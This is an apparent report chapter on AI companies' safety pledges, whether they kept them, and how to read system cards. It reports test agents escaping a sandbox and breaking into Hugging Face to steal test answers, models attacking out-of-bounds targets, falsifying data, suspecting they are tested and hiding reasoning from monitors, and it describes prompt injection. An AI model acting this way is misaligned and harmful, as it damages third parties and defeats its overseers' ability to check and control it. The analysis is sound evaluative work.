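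Neither table includes the people who would get hurt. The numbers can explain why a company rushes, but rushing is excusable only if being careful would require a greater sacrifice than anyone could fairly ask. We excuse some people who do wrong under threat of death. Losing customers to a competitor is a much smaller loss, and few people would accept it as an excuse from a drug company that had skipped its trials. The companies' better argument is that the public wouldn't be any safer if one company slowed down alone.

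### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic used that argument when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

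Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to rush is greatest.

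The promise to match careful competitors is what one would expect from a company in the assurance game. The promise also depends on verification, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives further reasons for the change. Its tests for biological risk can no longer show that the danger is low, but they don't show that it is high either, so they are weak grounds for asking others to act. Federal politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections Anthropic might need at higher levels could be impossible for one company to build, and it cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

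In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defends the new version of Anthropic's policy, which he led the work on. He also helped to invent such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He notes that METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals wouldn't stop, and he thinks a lone pause would probably look like a false alarm. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because he finds it implausible that the other developers would all hold back if Anthropic did. If he is right, better inspection wouldn't be enough to stop the race. He allows that pausing alone to raise the alarm might one day be the best option, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had tied its own hands.

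Gallagher agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but concludes that companies shouldn't write their own rules. She quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

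Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but it can't claim that competition took it by surprise. It had rivals in 2023, and METR's proposal discussed this problem. People who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge have reason to feel misled. In the company's favour, it announced the change openly, before it reached the higher levels at which it expected to be unable to keep the pledge.

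METR's exception also required a company that continued because of its rivals to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic now promises regular reports on any gap between its protections and what it recommends for the industry. That is useful, but a reader could miss something in a long report that would be obvious in a plain admission. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July and still shows the commitments about competitors in an appendix.

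### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, including ways to verify that it was happening, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

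Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count that put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Yet OpenAI had just done so. Axios reports that Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. A short pause after an embarrassing accident is much easier than a long one to prevent an accident, but OpenAI's pause does show that it is too strong to say no company can slow down alone.

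In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Agreements among rivals to limit what they produce can break competition law, so Amodei wants government support for some of the other proposals.

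Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the proposal, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. But President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Some readers suspected it was a marketing exercise, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed draft papers to sell shares to the public.

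In November, Amodei called for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the speed of AI self-improvement and the overall pace of development. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out, or whether he would want a pause if everyone joined it. Mowshowitz also says that the evaluators aren't getting all the access the companies promised.

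If these executives mean what they say, they are in the assurance game, and trustworthy inspection would help a lot. But they give up little by supporting a slowdown that begins only when everyone else agrees, especially after the president has ruled it out. What a company does before its rivals agree is better evidence of what it wants. It can make sacrifices such as opening its records to inspectors, spending longer on tests, or holding back a model it has doubts about.

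### Safety as everyone's job

OpenAI has also argued that safety depends on society as a whole. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes an essay by Altman and Pachocki on what they call resilience, meaning the people, organisations and systems that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. They compare it to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving.

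The comparison is right that the work of safety is shared. Banks have to prepare for fraud with cloned voices, and hospitals have to patch their computers, whatever OpenAI does. Some dangerous models will come from developers who ignore every rule, so society would be foolish to rely entirely on careful developers.

But better roads and drivers were only part of the reason cars became safer. In 1966 the US Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for new cars, and manufacturers had to fit seat belts before anyone could wear them. Faulty brakes are also still unacceptable when a pedestrian is careless.

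Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. Hugging Face's security staff, acting as part of society's defences, stopped an attack that OpenAI's safeguards had failed to prevent. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it is strengthening its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on California's claims, but Hugging Face could hardly have done more to meet its share of the responsibility.

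Resilience also takes time and information. A hospital can't prepare for an unknown kind of attack by a model released last week. A developer that expects society to adapt therefore takes on extra duties to warn people early and leave them enough time to prepare.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

All these arguments leave out whether the people in danger agreed to the risk. Even a careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and if each had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most pedestrians also travel by road at times, and food and ambulances reach them by the same roads.

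The case for advanced AI is less clear. Its benefits could be enormous, even for people who never use it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so slowing down also harms people. But a developer's owners gain far more from an early release than a stranger does, though the stranger may be in just as much danger. Under Hansson's test, we must also ask whether developing AI slightly more slowly would be fairer. Amodei himself thinks it would keep most of the benefits and remove much of the risk.

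Consent is an even harder problem. People who sign up for a chatbot have at least accepted its terms, but nobody at Hugging Face agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. No company could ask eight billion people for permission. Elected governments can accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, as they do when they license airports and power stations. Companies don't have that authority, and they wouldn't gain it by agreeing among themselves.

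Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the employees' letter for playing down those dangers. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he says that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he says, it would close immediately. Some researchers put the risk far below his range, and closing one bridge is much less disruptive than stopping a technology. But a company that accepts even a 2 per cent chance can't reasonably treat the decision to proceed as its alone to make.

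### What governments owe

Weak regulation is a failure by governments, which owe their citizens rules made before a disaster, officials able to check whether companies follow them, and reasons for their decisions. The lawmakers behind three state laws call the recent incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Gallagher reports that the White House proposed in March to override state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

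The federal government could still restrict AI companies, however. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. The government acted with few published rules, so neither the companies nor the public could easily tell what standard a model had to meet to count as safe.

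Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but points to accounting, where an expert board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Companies therefore can't choose the rules they are audited against.

A government's failure can partly excuse a company that lacked something only a government can provide, such as protection from foreign intelligence agencies or permission to agree on limits with its rivals. It doesn't excuse a company for leaving out a precaution it could have taken by itself. For example, OpenAI could have isolated its test environment properly without a new law.

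American officials make the competition argument too, saying that China will overtake them if they restrain their companies. Amodei shares the worry, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tight controls on chip exports to China alongside any slowdown. The two tables apply to countries as well as to companies. If each government would rush even when it knew the other was being careful, they need penalties, which neither can easily impose on the other. If each would rather be careful as long as the other is, each needs a way to check on the other. In September the White House announced an incident hotline with China. A hotline lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but doesn't let either see what the other's companies are building.

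## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their word?

The developer in the clinic's case had a duty to look for dangerous medical advice whether or not it had promised to. The Biden administration took the same view of real developers. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, says that companies already have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and that the commitments are a first step towards meeting it. What does a promise add if the company already has the duty?

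A promise makes a developer's duty more definite. If a developer promises that outside pharmacists will test every medical model before release, it can't say afterwards that its own staff were good enough judges of drug interactions. The promise also shows that the developer had noticed the danger and thought the precaution practical, so it can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the danger or that the testing cost too much. In court, a broken promise may be evidence that a company deceived its customers.

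Breaking a promise also gives particular people grounds for complaint. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that if you deliberately lead someone to expect something of you, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, you must normally do it unless she releases you. If the clinic chose this model over a cheaper one because the developer promised to involve pharmacists, and the developer then didn't, it has wronged the clinic even if the model turns out to be safe.

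AI companies usually make their promises to more than one group. They made the 2023 commitments to the White House, but one stated aim was to earn the public's trust. Customers, legislators and researchers choosing an employer could all have relied on them. If a company breaks a promise, some people have a stronger complaint than others. A researcher who turned down another job because the company promised her team computing power has lost something she can't easily get back. Someone who never heard of the promise can still complain if the company is careless, but not that it misled her.

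### When may a company change a promise?

Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. The public has no way to release an AI company from its promises, and the company can't release itself. A change of government doesn't by itself release the company either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies' commitments stayed in place.

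Companies should be able to change some of their promises, because a test that was useful in 2023 may be useless now. The companies that signed a later set of commitments in Seoul said that their approaches might evolve, and promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons. That is a good start, but timing matters too. A teacher can change the pass mark before an exam, but if she lowers it after marking her own son's paper, even good reasons are unlikely to satisfy people. A company should announce a change before the old promise becomes inconvenient, and give the people who relied on it time to respond. It should also say plainly whether the new promise protects people as well as the old one did. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it did better at giving notice of the change than at maintaining the same level of protection.

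Withdrawing a promise ends only the duties that the promise created. The developer could announce in good time that it will no longer use outside pharmacists, but it would still have to find another way to make sure its model doesn't hurt patients.

### From the White House to Seoul and back

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the eight commitments, the companies said they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also said they would help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI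 to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

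In May 2024, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

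A safety framework is a set of "if-then" promises. The company lists the dangers it will test for, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of capability that would make a model dangerous in each area. If a model reaches that level, or the company can't rule out that it has, certain safeguards must be in place before release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with Critical capability could create new routes. Severe harm is defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a High model and, for a Critical one, during development as well. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable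 safeguards.

These promises depend on the company noticing that a model has reached the threshold. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Transformer's *Going in blind*, warns that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". A company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because its tests were too weak to trigger the safeguards.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is a single page and asks each company for four layers of control:

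1. Technical controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", though it isn't legally enforceable. He is right that breaking one's word can be wrong even when no law forbids it. But the accord binds the signatories only to what they agreed, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this doesn't include a common auditor or a single testing method. Basu (2026) sums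 up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The public can at least read the accord. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government and the companies had worked out another voluntary framework earlier in the year, for official review of new models, and kept the text private. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in September to publish it. A company may have a duty to the government to follow a secret framework, but nobody else can check whether it does.

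### Promises that nobody could catch a company breaking

A promise can be hard to check because its wording is vague or because the evidence is inside the company. The table sorts some of the main promises by these two criteria.

| Promise | Is it clear what would break it? | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on every significant new model (2023) | Mostly, but companies dispute which models count | Yes |
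| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders (2023) | Mostly | Only with access to the company |
| Withhold a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds (2024) | Only if the company has set precise thresholds | Only with access to the test results |
| Work with an independent auditor (2026) | Partly, because the accord sets no method of testing | Only if the auditor's name and role are public |
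| Empower trust and safety teams (2023) | No | No |

The promise to withhold a dangerous model matters far more than the promise to publish a document, and it is much harder to check. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not agree that the public should be able to make that assessment. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised to share more with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

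Vague promises can do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A company that promises to "empower" its safety team gets some credit for the promise, but a critic who thinks the team is powerless has no agreed standard to judge it by.

### How did companies score on the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues tried to supply such a standard. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two team members separately scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December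 2024.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes safety guidance.

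The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average score of 92.2 per cent. Companies that didn't produce such material got the points automatically, which raised the average. Among the eight that did produce it, the average was 83.9 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, and either would be the lowest for any commitment. Palantir seems to account for the difference, since the paper lists it among 11 companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the results table. On individual indicators, every company had reported what its model could do, which also helps to advertise the model. Only Google and Inflection had shown that they empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens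 understand the technology.

A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything about how a company kept its word. Meta scored zero on protecting its model weights, but it may have protected them well without saying how, and a full description of its security would help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that companies could safely disclose more, because other companies already have.

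A point doesn't prove much either, because a company could earn one for useful steps even when its other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same without signing. The 53.3 per cent is best read as measuring how much the companies had shown by the end of 2024.

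Wang and colleagues judged the companies more strictly than the companies judged themselves. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who report security flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it hadn't said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic had a web page that listed each of its commitments beside what it had done about it. The researchers recommend that other companies do the same, but add that the page doesn't show whether Anthropic met their standard.

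### Promises kept

Some promises have clearly changed what companies do. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published safety frameworks shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, as promised. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is how a framework is meant to work, since the company accepted the burden of the safeguards before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous.

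At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that let the American institute test their models directly. They were the only companies to which Wang and colleagues gave a point for sharing information with government.

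OpenAI has also started to act on Altman's promise of September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would begin the work. Two months is quick for an arrangement of this kind. But Mowshowitz has complained that the evaluators don't get enough access, which is a reason to count the promise as begun but not yet kept.

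### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated the model as High capability in biology and applied the safeguards it uses for similar models. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

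The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. The framework lists these, as well as safeguards against misuse, for a model with High cyber capability. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from pursuing aims its makers never intended, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project argued that the release also broke SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks.

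OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

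OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended, and it makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. The company also explained its reading openly in the system card. But courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same principle seems fair here, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and readers had no reason to suspect a second condition until a model met the first. OpenAI also assumed that the model might have dangerous cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, but it didn't make the same assumption about autonomy, for which it had no definitive test either.

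The accuser, the Midas Project, also deserves some scrutiny, since it campaigns against practices it dislikes at AI companies. In 2025 it helped compile "The OpenAI Files", which, according to Fortune (2025), used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI subpoenaed the group that year during its litigation with Musk, and the group denies that he funds it. Its most reliable work concerns documents that anyone can look up. For example, it pointed out that xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, which the company published that August. A post reprinted in *AI #177 Part 1* says that a later revision, apparently of the same framework, removed its only two numerical limits on acceptable risk. The Midas Project's charge about GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, depends on how one reads a disputed sentence.

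### Late and missing safety reports

In March 2025, Google gave the public access to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental. It published its first safety report on the model only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

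OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. It said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

The wording of the 2023 commitments helps both companies a little. The signatories promised reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope" but set no deadline, so a late report keeps to the letter of the promise while defeating its purpose. The same passage explains that users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and Gemini's users lacked that information for several weeks. Calling the model experimental doesn't help much when any member of the public can use it, since people need, if anything, more warning about an experimental model.

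OpenAI's defence depends on what "frontier" means. The July 2023 text covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered, because it was more capable than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as models improve, OpenAI's defence is plausible, but then a company could keep releasing models just behind the leaders, each more capable than the last, and never have to publish a report. A better rule would require a report whenever a new model could do any harm that the company's earlier reports hadn't dealt with.

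xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025 and published one the following month. In 2026 the Midas Project made a similar complaint about Grok 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports its argument that SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, may have broken California law by failing to publish the required information. That would be more serious than a broken promise, though so far it is the watchdog's view and not a court's.

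Google says it tested Gemini before release. If it did, users had the protection of the tests even though they lacked the promised document. A company that had done no tests would have failed in its original duty as well as broken its promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which researchers need in large amounts to train and test models. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff to other work.

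*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team. They all said the team never received anything close to a fifth, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 or 2 per cent, according to Tech Brew.

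OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. A few months later it told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI also called the new team its chief bet. A researcher who joined because of the announcement could reasonably have expected the team to get a large share of that computing power, and the reported figures are far below that.

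It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI would have broken the pledge, because nobody defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with 1 per cent was on schedule when OpenAI closed it, and the company has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. Few people would accept that reading, since OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

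The pledge has also changed. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Taken literally, this promises more than the original pledge, which covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But it is easier to keep if "safety efforts" include routine work such as filtering a chatbot's answers. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't clarify what work counts towards the 20 per cent.

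In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That matches the percentage in OpenAI's 2023 promise. Monitoring catches models that misbehave and may be worth the money, but it isn't the research that OpenAI promised. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of the original fifth it has used so far and which projects it counted.

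## What can the public learn from company reports and outside ratings?

Even when a developer keeps its promise to publish a safety report on time, readers still have to decide how much of it to believe. The main report on a new model is its system card. The format grew out of the model card, a short standard document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. System cards are usually much longer and cover how well the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily people can trick it, whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions, what dangerous skills it has, and which safeguards the company has added.

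The developer's staff write the system card, choose most of the tests and decide what to leave out. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, which the developer summarises. The developer can also edit the card after publishing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with a list of corrections. One lowers a test score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. Another changes the description of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original commitment. Without the list, readers would have had to compare saved copies to notice the change.

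### Sorting the claims in one card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) mostly compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can check some of the card's safety claims much more easily than others.

| What OpenAI reports | Astra | Sol | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on HealthBench Professional, a public test of medical answers | 64.7 | 60.5 | Repeat the test |
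| Chance that hidden instructions hijack the model within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% | Compare OpenAI's own tests with this result from Gray Swan, a testing company |
| Attacks on planted targets that were out of bounds | 0% | 55.4% | Compare with a related government test |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 flags | 73 flags | Take the company's word |

The clinic could repeat the medical test itself, because the questions and the model are both public. It could also check OpenAI's arithmetic. Long answers tend to collect more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, which does give the adjusted score of 64.7. Public tests can still be run incorrectly, and on 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests wrong. The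 clinic also can't tell from a good average whether Astra would warn a patient on warfarin about ibuprofen.

The second claim concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks. Gray Swan's result looks much worse, partly because it counts a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeds. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent per attempt would add up to about 3 per cent over 15 independent attempts. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the use of different attacks. Astra was harder to hijack than Sol in both tests, so that part of the claim is fairly credible, although readers have Gray Swan's figures only from OpenAI.

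For the third claim, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they weren't allowed to attack. It designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra never attacked the planted target. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

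AISI's result shows that zero attacks in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, because OpenAI gives no AISI figure for Sol. Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was fake, so it isn't clear what it would do in a real one.

A favourable result from an outside tester can also be weak evidence. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting contained suspicions that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about the model either way.

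Nobody outside OpenAI can check the fourth claim. The tasks came from its employees' work, OpenAI built the program that simulated the results of the model's actions, and its own monitor decided what counted as serious. Readers can check the arithmetic behind the 53 per cent reduction, from 73 to 34, but little else. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* admits that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The public also has to take OpenAI's word that it now encrypts saved copies of Astra.

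### What can a reader infer from a gap?

Suppose the developer in the clinic's case reports that its model gave no dangerous answers about painkillers, but doesn't report how many questions it asked. If a model fails none of *n* independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate on such questions is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10 per cent for 30 questions and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. Without the number of questions, readers can't calculate the limit, and they shouldn't assume that the number was small or large.

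High scores are also hard to interpret if the test questions might have been in the model's training data, because the model could have memorized the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it studied adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

A test that appears in one card and is missing from the next without explanation is a reason for suspicion. A card that mentions no failures is a weaker one, because it doesn't prove that the company is hiding any. OpenAI explained that it dropped two older tests of prompt injection because they were too easy for recent models. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it said it was removing a chart "to reduce confusion". The chart compared how often models reason about how they will be graded or monitored. That may be a good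 reason for removing it, but someone who has only the current version can't judge.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were switched on during a test. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Sol did something harmful and unintended, such as making an unauthorised payment, in 18.8 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 8.0 per cent when Sol had instructions on when to ask the user for permission. If OpenAI had published only the second figure, a business that left out those instructions would have badly underestimated the risk. The instructions made little difference for Astra, with rates of 3.4 and 3.0 per cent. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the figures do not estimate how often the models behave this way in ordinary use.

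Safeguards can also prevent outsiders from repeating a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. The version for general use won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An outsider who gets a refusal learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do without it.

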